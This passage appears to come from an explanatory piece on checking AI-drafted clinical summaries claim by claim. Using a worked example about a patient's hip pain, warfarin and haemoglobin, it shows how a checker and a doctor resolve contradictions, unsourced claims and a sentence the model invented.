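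The editor has logged which words came from the doctor. The checker splits the passage into seven claims and compares them with the notes. Unlike VeriFact, it uses separate labels for contradiction and partial support, because the two problems lead to different questions.

| Claim | Author | First verdict | What the doctor does | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pain was in his right hip | Doctor, correcting the model | Supported | Nothing | Supported |
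| An X-ray showed no fracture | Model | Supported | Nothing | Supported |
| He stopped taking warfarin last month | Doctor | Contradicted | Confirms the claim and corrects the medication list | Attested, conflict resolved |
| He fell at home two days before admission | Doctor | Not addressed | Names the daughter as the source | Attested |
| Bruising explains the pain | Doctor | Partly supported | Marks it as a clinical judgement | Attested |
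| His haemoglobin was 11.2 | Doctor | Not addressed | Links the blood result, then corrects the number | Supported |
| He lives alone | Model | Not addressed | Finds no source and deletes it | Removed |

The software sends the contradiction about warfarin for correction first. It shows the doctor the claim next to the old medication list and prompts them to identify which is wrong, without rewriting the summary. The doctor explains that the list is out of date and corrects it, so the next draft is less likely to repeat the error. A pharmacist could add independent evidence by looking up when the patient last collected the drug.

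The notes don't mention the haemoglobin level because the laboratory keeps its results in another system. The doctor links the result, and the checker opens it and finds 12.1, which shows that the doctor had swapped two digits. If the software had accepted the doctor's number without checking it, the error would have gone into the signed record.

The model invented the sentence about living alone, and the doctor missed it while editing. A hurried doctor might miss it again and attest to it along with everything else. The software can make this less likely by not accepting attestation alone for claims the model wrote, so that the doctor has to name a source for each one or remove it. The daughter had mentioned that she lives with her father, so the doctor deletes the sentence.

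The doctor answers five questions in all, probably in a minute or two. The passage now has six claims. The checker has compared three of them with documents, and the other three depend on the doctor.

The workflow would still miss a wrong date for the fall. If the daughter misremembered it, the doctor would have reported her words faithfully, and the software would have nothing to compare them with. The software can suggest rewording the sentence to "According to his daughter, he fell at home two days before admission". That sentence is true even if she was mistaken, and the next doctor who needs the date will know whom to ask.
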